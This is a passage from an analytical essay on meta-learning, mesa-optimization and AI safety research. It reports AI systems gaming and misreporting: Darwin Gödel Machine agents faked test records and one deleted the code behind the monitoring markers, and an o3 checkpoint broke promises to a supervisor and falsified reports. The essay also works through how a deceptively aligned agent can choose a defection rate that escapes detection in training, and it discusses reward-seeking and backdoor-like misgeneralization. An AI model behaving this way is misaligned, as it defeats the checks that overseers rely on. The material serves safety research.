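Two other cases are missed opportunities. Hubinger and colleagues used a formula to argue that varied tasks favour a general inner search, although Chalmers's 1990 experiments offered a way to measure a related effect. Their only example of deceptive alignment was an imagined agent. The 1997 success-story system was not deceptive, but it could postpone the checks on its own changes, so researchers could have used it to study in practice how a learner influences its own evaluation. There is no evidence that either omission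 delayed a specific safety measure.

Meta-learning researchers gave little attention to risk. In January 2019, *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* described how an inner loop keeps learning with frozen weights and can have "very different properties" from the outer loop that trained it. The difference was welcome there because the goal was to get causal reasoning from a simpler, model-free training method. Five months later, Hubinger and colleagues warned that, because of the same difference, the safety properties of the outer process may not carry over to the inner one.

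Since then, researchers have also used the new name without implying the danger described in 2019. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) uses "mesa-optimization" to mean the inner-loop algorithm of in-context learning, and Irie and Gershman also use the term broadly. Neither use requires that the learned objective differ from the training objective, or even that nobody chose it. A reader who learns that mesa-optimization is common in transformers could therefore conclude that the danger is common too, although the evidence concerns only learning inside the network.

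## What a learned learning algorithm aims at outside training

Training selects a learner by its score on the training tasks, but that score no longer affects the learner once training ends. Researchers saw the consequences in every period. Chalmers's single-task learning rules failed on new tasks, optimizers trained on short runs were too greedy on long ones, and meta-trained agents applied the prior from their training tasks where it did not fit. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues added the hypothetical case of an agent that keeps its skill but uses it for a different goal, such as reaching red objects instead of doors. The best real example then available came from biology.

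### The analogy with evolution

Natural selection favours genes that lead to more surviving descendants, but the humans it produced mostly aim at other things, such as food, sex, status and company. Pursuing these tended to lead to descendants in ancestral conditions, and people still want them now that conditions have changed. The taste for sugar that once helped people find ripe fruit now leads them to buy soft drinks. People also use contraception to avoid having children, relying on intelligence that evolved because it helped their ancestors leave more descendants.

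Neuroscientists use the comparison with evolution to explain where fast learning comes from. Evolution slowly shapes a brain and its reward system, and the brain then learns quickly within one lifetime. Safety researchers use the same comparison as a warning, because the brain ended up with aims of its own. Adam Scholl combined the two uses in the 2020 dispute. He argued that if one learning process in the human brain has trained another, then the only highly competent general learner we know of has this structure, and future AI systems may well have it too. A single case proves that this structure is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common it is.

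The AI researcher Quintin Pope has objected that the analogy between evolution and gradient descent compares the wrong levels. Natural selection changes genomes, which specify a brain's layout and innate rewards but not the connection strengths that experience produces. Gradient descent sets the connection strengths directly. Training would then correspond to learning within a lifetime, and evolution to the engineers' choice of architecture and reward. If so, we can infer little about gradient descent from people's indifference to how many descendants they have.

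This objection is weaker for meta-learning, but it still applies. In a system such as RL², the slow weights do correspond to the genome, since they stay fixed while learning happens in the activations. But gradient descent can adjust every detail of the inner procedure after every batch of tasks, whereas natural selection responds mainly to how many descendants an organism leaves. The analogy therefore fits the two-level structure of these systems better than the trainer's degree of control.

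Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them pursue it. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text about how people train language models, which might make the intended aim easier to learn. But biologists who understand fitness still use contraception, so understanding a selection criterion is not enough to make someone want to meet it. Knowledge of the training process also makes new aims possible, such as getting a high score from whatever process assigns it.

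### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a real counterpart to the red-seeking agent. The agent was trained on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, where it had to run and jump past obstacles and was rewarded for collecting a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so collecting the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, jumping as skilfully as before.

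Moving the coin in some of the training levels made the failure rarer, but this correction can be weak. If the coin is out of place in one level out of 50, an agent that always runs to the end still collects at least 98% of the coins, so it would gain little reward from learning to seek the coin instead.

The CoinRun agent does not need to learn anything new within a level. Later in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues described a case that is closer to misdirected learning. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which it could learn by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it and kept receiving penalties.

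Neither agent needs an inner optimizer to fail in this way. The rule "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" is enough to explain the behaviour in CoinRun, and it involves no search. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions CoinRun alongside a 2018 pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray. Nobody would say that classifier has a goal. In the 2020 dispute, Shah had already regretted that people treated mesa-optimizers separately from the wider problem of systems whose capabilities carry over to new situations but whose objectives do not.

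Shah's description is useful because researchers can check it from behaviour alone. But it doesn't cover how severe a failure could be, which depends partly on whether the agent can search for strategies that never came up in training.

One game with one built-in coincidence also cannot show which of several possible goals an agent will adopt. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for regularities across more than 100 training pipelines, in which agents learned one or more tasks in sequence, and tested behaviour in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. Salient features influenced which goals the agents pursued.

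Economists have modeled the same question formally. In *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026), an agent follows its training in the situations that training covered and its own bias everywhere else. Training also shifts the bias. The agent adopts the new bias that minimizes a weighted average of two losses, one judged by its old bias and one by its new bias.

Suppose that the right action is always 0, the original bias is 1 and losses are squared distances. Training covers half of all situations, and the two losses have equal weight. If training prescribes the action a, the new bias is

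(1 + a)/2

If the trainer prescribes the right action, 0, the bias in the untrained half is 0.5 and the trainer's average loss is 0.125. If the trainer prescribes −0.2 instead, this causes a small error in the trained half but reduces the bias in the untrained half to 0.4, so the average loss falls to 0.10. Gao and Wolitzky find that the best training generally overcorrects in this way.

The benefit vanishes if the agent can have any pattern of biases, because it can then comply in the situations training covers and keep its old bias in all others. A large neural network may be flexible enough to do this. Whether it does depends on which patterns gradient descent tends to produce, which the model does not specify.

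### Habit or goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people should not assume a learner will pursue reward itself outside training. In Turner's view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and an agent need not represent reward at all. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example, from a later essay, of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds near the centre of its view. Each success strengthens the reflex, but the reflex is only about trash. The robot would not press a button that delivered unlimited reward unless training had also taught it to press buttons.

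Turner's argument does not rule out that training can produce a desire for reward. The later essay, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, predicts that a pattern of computation will spread to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets it selected, though the pattern's initial likelihood also matters. Training could therefore select either a reflex for grabbing trash or a plan to earn reward by grabbing trash.

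An agent that aims at reward and an agent with a habit of grabbing trash behave the same way as long as grabbing trash earns reward, but their behaviour can differ once they learn something new about the reward. If they find out that the grader now rewards leaving trash alone, the agent that aims at reward will change its behaviour at once, while the agent with the habit will keep grabbing trash until further training weakens the habit. Animal psychologists have used a similar test since the early 1980s. They train a rat to press a lever for food, separately teach it to associate that food with illness, then see whether it still presses the lever.

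### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, carried out a test of this kind on language models in July 2026. The *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The procedure goes as follows:

1. A language model writes thousands of articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. The second set reverses these preferences.
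2. The researchers train one copy of the tested model on each set.
3. Both copies write code for the same tasks.
4. The researchers compare how often each copy uses a given style. If the style follows the grader's supposed preference, the model is siding with the grader.

The documents always described a conflict between the grader's preference and someone else's because, in early trials, models given only one party's preference tended to infer that other parties shared it. The researchers also avoided putting the preferences in the prompt, where a model might disbelieve them or suspect a test.

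To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned toward the grader. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the size of a gap is more informative when comparing related models than on its own.

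They then tested four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of four parties and two directions of preference. The fourth party was a fictional EU law, included as a control. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew from early to late in the run, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

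Coding style is harmless, so another test makes satisfying the grader conflict with being honest. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
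| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at a rate close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not have changed so easily. The late checkpoint also gave similar results in a second test, which involved falsifying reports.

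The trend might arise only because later checkpoints absorb the documents better. The small gaps between the other parties do not rule this out, because a model that is indifferent between users and leadership would show no gap however well it had learned their preferences. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the trend. Their test cannot tell whether a model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or to protect some other objective, the case Hubinger and colleagues called deceptive alignment.

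The effect may not be general. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that the effect did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Deliberately training models to cheat also had uneven results. In versions of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flawed tests, the average gap in favour of the grader on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, but in a similar pair of Kimi K2.5 models it rose only from 2 to 15.

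These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning produces only habits, but they are compatible with Turner's actual claim, because reward largely became a target in one training run and apparently did not in another. Even when models pursue high scores, "reward" may be too specific a name for their aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar aims are at least as plausible, and Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent".

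### Why such a trait might spread

If reward-seeking does grow in some training runs, the next step is to explain why, and here the comparison with evolution has become more exact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula for how any trait of a model's outputs changes in one step of training. Let s be the amount of the trait in an output, and let ω be the output's new probability divided by its old one. The average of the trait then changes by

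change in average s = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to become more likely. It is the selection term of the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. The equation's other term covers changes in the trait score of the same output, and it is zero for traits that depend only on the output.

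Suppose that a model agrees with a user's hint in 40% of its answers. The answers that agree are right 75% of the time and the others 50% of the time. An update that rewards only correctness makes each correct answer 1.1 times as likely, and so each wrong one 0.85 times as likely. Agreement rises to

0.4 × (0.75 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 0.85) = 0.415

Agreement rose from 40% to 41.5%, although nobody rewarded it, because it tended to accompany correct answers. If the answers that agreed had been right only 25% of the time, the same boost to correct answers would have lowered agreement to 39%. Soubki and colleagues call this effect *trait hitchhiking*. They tested the formula on a language model with half a billion weights, which learned arithmetic from questions with hints of varying reliability. The formula closely matched the measured change in how much wrong hints swayed the model's answers.

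That match is less impressive than it sounds. Calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update, so the formula only accounts for a change that has already happened. It is also plain algebra, true of any process that changes the frequencies of things, so it would hold equally for a habit and a goal.

Forecasts are harder, but they have begun to work for simple traits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes fitting a single constant on one training run and using it to predict the reward gains in 318 runs. The predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) used the model from before reinforcement learning to predict whether its answers would at first become longer or shorter, and was correct in three settings.

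Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, applies the selection approach to misaligned traits, with a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

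A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, split evenly among the kinds of environment, and each update raises the relative weight of any pattern that earned reward by 1%. Each habit earns reward in only one kind of environment, while reward-seeking earns it in all of them but starts out 1,000 times as rare as each habit. With two kinds of environment, each habit is reinforced by 500 updates and grows about 145-fold. Reward-seeking is reinforced by all 1,000 and grows about 21,000-fold, but is still only about a seventh as common as either habit. With ten kinds, each habit is reinforced by only 100 updates and grows 2.7-fold, so reward-seeking ends up nearly eight times as common as any of them.

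The calculation assumes that habits never carry over from one environment to another and that reward-seeking always earns as much reward as the right habit. Where those assumptions roughly hold, more varied training, the standard remedy for goal misgeneralization, has a drawback. Variety gave Chalmers more general learning rules, and moving the coin teaches an agent to look for coins, but no variety of training levels penalizes an agent for working out what the grader rewards and doing it.

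Variety can also spread traits that people want. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and acceptance of correction in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. The improvement extended beyond the domains used in training, but a model that had only learned what graders like would also improve wherever it expected a grader. Training may even strengthen a motive that it was supposed to weaken. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, gives the example of *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting a flawed test is acceptable, so that the model will connect cheating with following instructions. The technique might instead reinforce reward-seeking and tie it to certain environments. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help settle such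 cases. If models trained to be truthful stayed truthful after coming to believe that the grader rewarded something else, their honesty would not depend on the score.

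## Testing and inspecting systems that keep learning after training

A release test measures a system's behaviour in the situations the testers thought to try. If the system learns while in use, its behaviour also depends on the inputs it has received since it started. A tester could run the coin-flipping LSTM on all 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips. But a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁰ possible four-token prompts, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

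### What frozen weights guarantee

Freezing the weights does not fix the function that the network computes. The equivalence that Dherin and colleagues proved between a prompt and a weight change has an exact formula. Let a be the output of the attention layer for some item without the prompt, and let d be the difference the prompt makes to that output. The prompt then has the same effect as adding

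ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to the weights W of the next layer. This is an outer product, like a single write to a fast weight memory, and Dherin and colleagues show that it is the smallest change that matches the layer's inputs exactly. Each prompt produces a different ΔW, so a tester who runs one model on two prompts is in effect testing two networks. Frozen weights do guarantee that clearing the context brings back the network the tester started with.

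Hubinger and colleagues considered whether developers could make deployment so similar to training that a deceptive system would never detect the change. They listed differences that would be hard to remove. The system may run for longer than it did in training or have more memories to draw on. It may move from a simulation to the real world, and its weights stop changing. Removing every difference would also rule out new problems, which people want these systems to solve.

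Testing with longer runs and more memories matters even if the system is not hiding anything. In one of the paper's examples, a system follows a simple strategy that suits its developers until it has run long enough to discover a complicated one that does not. The system would pass a short test, and the result would be accurate for short runs.

A deceptive system could also gamble without detecting any difference. In the earlier example with two corners, training rewards an agent for reaching A, but its own objective is to reach B as often as possible over two training episodes and three later ones. Suppose it cannot tell the episodes apart and goes to B with a probability of 0.61 each time. Its average number of visits to B is

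0.61 + 0.39 × 0.61 + 0.39² × 3 × 0.61 ≈ 1.13

This is better than the single visit it would get by always choosing B. Such an agent is easy to catch, because it goes to B during training 85% of the time. But with 999 training episodes and a much longer period of use, the best probability is only about 1 in 1,000. The agent would then finish training without visiting B about 37% of the time.

Many safety arguments rely on a system being unable to do something. In the 2020 forum dispute, one participant pointed out that such an argument fails if the system can learn the missing skill while in use. The participant also doubted that restricting a system to recognizing familiar tasks would help much, because people can misjudge how far its existing skills extend. A system may also have a skill that tests suggest it lacks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and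 Dunlap (2026) examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Examples that change general behaviour

Learning from context can change a model's behavior beyond the task at hand. The first evidence of such broad changes came from training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code.

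In that experiment the change was in the weights, so a test of the finished model could reveal it. In October 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported a similar effect from examples in the prompt alone. Narrow examples led three leading models to give broadly misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, and up to 58% of the time with more examples.

Harmless examples in a prompt can also make a model's answers less aligned. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B true, harmless biographical facts, then asked it unrelated questions (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). Another language model scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. The average fell from about 92 to 53 on five questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. The broader set is a better guide to the general effect, because the five questions were unusually sensitive to it. Several other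 sets of facts had no effect.

Berczi and colleagues explain this as Bayesian inference about which character the model should play. On this view, facts that fit a character familiar from training make that character more likely, while a list of unrelated facts doesn't make any particular character more likely. The change can be abrupt. Suppose a character starts with odds of one in a million and each fact doubles the odds. After 15 facts its probability is only 3%, so a test that stopped there would find almost no sign of the character, but after 20 it is 51% and after 25 it is 97%.

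Prompts can also counteract a change in the weights. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on similar facts and then put ordinary assistant answers in its prompt. This recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes of fine-tuning, but only 14% after five. Testers therefore cannot assess the risks from the weights and the context separately, because the same prompt may affect one version of a model much more than the next.

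### Looking for search in a chess network

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by its internal structure, so more tests of behaviour would not settle whether a network contains one in that sense. Researchers have to inspect the network's internals, and chess was a natural place to start because people had already argued over whether playing it well requires a learned search.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the program's hand-written search. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a word. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not, since these were more likely to require looking ahead.

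In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues tested this by *activation patching*:

1. They made a small change to the position that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version.
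2. They ran the network on both positions.
3. They repeated the run on the original position, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
4. They measured how much the probability of the correct first move fell.

Replacing the tenth layer's activations for the square where the third move ends had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square where the first move ends and the square they had changed, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only 37%.

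They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple probe could read the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

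Together these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in difficult positions. The probe shows that the network contains the information, and the interventions show that the network uses it. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several, which they would call search. The network also learned by imitating the results of an earlier version that used a hand-written search. It may therefore illustrate another idea from 2019, that a system trained to predict an optimizer may develop similar machinery.

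Cruz (2025) partly filled the gap in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, finding that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves, although this varies greatly with the position. However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" before its final output, and concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead. Inspectors who find a search procedure therefore still need to find out when it controls the system's behavior.

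### Plans in a box-pushing agent

The evidence for search is better in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent moves four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the game using model-free reinforcement learning, without building in a planner. Even so, the agents played better when they had extra time to compute.

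In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call this planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

They first trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the agent stores for that square. These probes did much better than similar probes given the board itself, so the agent had already computed much of what is needed to predict its own moves.

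The researchers then used the probes to watch plans develop. In one level, the agent marked out a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the short route turned out to be blocked. Plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several parts developed at once. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method. Bush and colleagues also steered the agent by changing the plans inside the network, which meets the third condition.

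Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, studied a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They found that its stored plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, a habit that training had encouraged and that gave it more time to compute before it moved a box. An observer who saw only the moves might mistake the circling for incompetence, and a test with a strict limit on moves would underestimate the agent.

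A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Certain activations represent the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square. Fixed weights extend these paths from square to square according to how each push would move the box, and negative values mark obstacles. The weights therefore contain part of a model of the game, which the agent learned in training.

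### How closely these networks fit the 2019 definition

| Requirement | Chess network | Sokoban agents |
|---|---|---|
| Represents possible future actions | Yes, up to seven moves ahead | Yes, about 50 steps ahead |
| Uses them to choose an action | Yes, in many difficult positions | Yes |
| Considers alternatives | Some evidence | Yes, it replaces routes that do not work |
| Ranks them by an explicit objective | Not shown | Not shown |

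The Sokoban agents come closer to the definition than the bandit players of 2016 or the transformers that learned regression, but their objective remains unclear. The targets are visible on the board and the plans extend backwards from them, so the goal may be part of the planning procedure instead of a separate score. The chess network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning, but its designers put it there, and the experiments do not show that the network uses it to rank moves.

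The safety concern depends on this missing piece. An inspector who could locate the objective might distinguish a system that seeks doors from one that seeks red objects before either entered a new maze. In these games, researchers knew in advance what a plan would look like and which squares to examine. They would not know what to look for, or where, when searching a language model for an unknown goal. Formal verification, which proves that a program has a certain property, faces a similar obstacle. Hubinger and colleagues noted that nobody had a formal specification of optimization to check a network against.

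### Nearer aims for interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team had long hoped to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the team now focuses on work that could help safety within about 18 months. A complete explanation has proved difficult, and other needs have become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Some have also misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators need to know why.

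The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, had described a similar change of direction at Google DeepMind.

For systems that learn in use, monitoring the current activations has an advantage over explaining the weights, because a monitor can respond to what the system has just picked up from its context. A complete explanation of the weights would describe the learning procedure, but someone would still have to work out what that procedure does with each new input.

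Some researchers think the older aim is still within reach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image network had seemed easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture. If this holds generally, inspection would be much easier, but researchers who know what each neuron responds to would still have to work out what the whole network is optimizing for.

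### Systems that keep what they learn

So far, clearing the context has always returned the system to a known state. The same is usually true of test-time training layers, which start each new text with the same fast weights. If developers keep the fast weights from one text to the next, or let an agent keep notes and edit its own program, the system people use gradually diverges from the one that passed the test.

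Even measuring such a system is difficult, because it can learn from the test. Levine and colleagues dealt with this in their work on AutoHebb, whose fast weights change in response to feedback. They gave a network pairs of neighbouring items from a hidden ranking of eight, and it learned which item in each pair ranked higher. They then froze the fast weights and tested the network on items further apart in the ranking. Without the freeze, feedback on early test questions could have helped it answer later ones. But a frozen test measures only what the network has already learned. AutoHebb networks also developed abilities that their outer training had not covered, such as handling larger problems, and testers can discover these only by letting the learning continue.

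Repeated testing becomes more important as changes accumulate. If each update has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one after 1,000 updates is 63%. If testers check every update and catch 95% of the faults, the chance that at least one gets through falls to about 5%. This assumes that an update cannot affect the test.

### From proofs to benchmarks

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids this problem in theory, because it changes its code only after proving that the change is useful. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for most changes to a practical AI system. In 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the proof with a test. It consists of a growing archive of coding agents that all use the same frozen language model. Each round goes as follows:

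1. The system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies a record of its failures and rewrites part of its own program, such as its tools for editing files.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. Part of such a gain can be luck, since if 80 agents each had a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, the best would typically score about 58% or 59%. That effect is much too small to explain a gain of 30 percentage points.

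The scores were a less reliable check on behaviour. Some agents wrote false records of running tests on their code and passing them. Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to reduce these fabrications, and measured its progress with a program that looked for special markers in the agents' records of tool use. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, although it had instructions to leave the markers alone. The researchers discovered this because they had kept a record of every change.

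The success-story algorithm of the 1990s let a learner postpone the check on its changes to itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent could alter the evidence used to check its changes. Requiring a valid proof that each change was an improvement would have prevented this only if the machine's axioms distinguished real improvement from a higher score.

Later in 2025, Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that an agent's own benchmark score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would become. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses which agents to modify based on the results of all their descendants, much as the success-story algorithm credited an early change with the rewards that followed it. This should make the search for better agents more efficient, but the descendants' scores are no harder to fake.

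The agents produced the evidence of their own tool use. A simpler precaution would have been to record which tools ran with a separate program that the agents could not edit. This would have exposed both the false test records and the missing markers. Schmidhuber's 1993 self-modifying network had a similar safeguard, since it could not change its own error measure.
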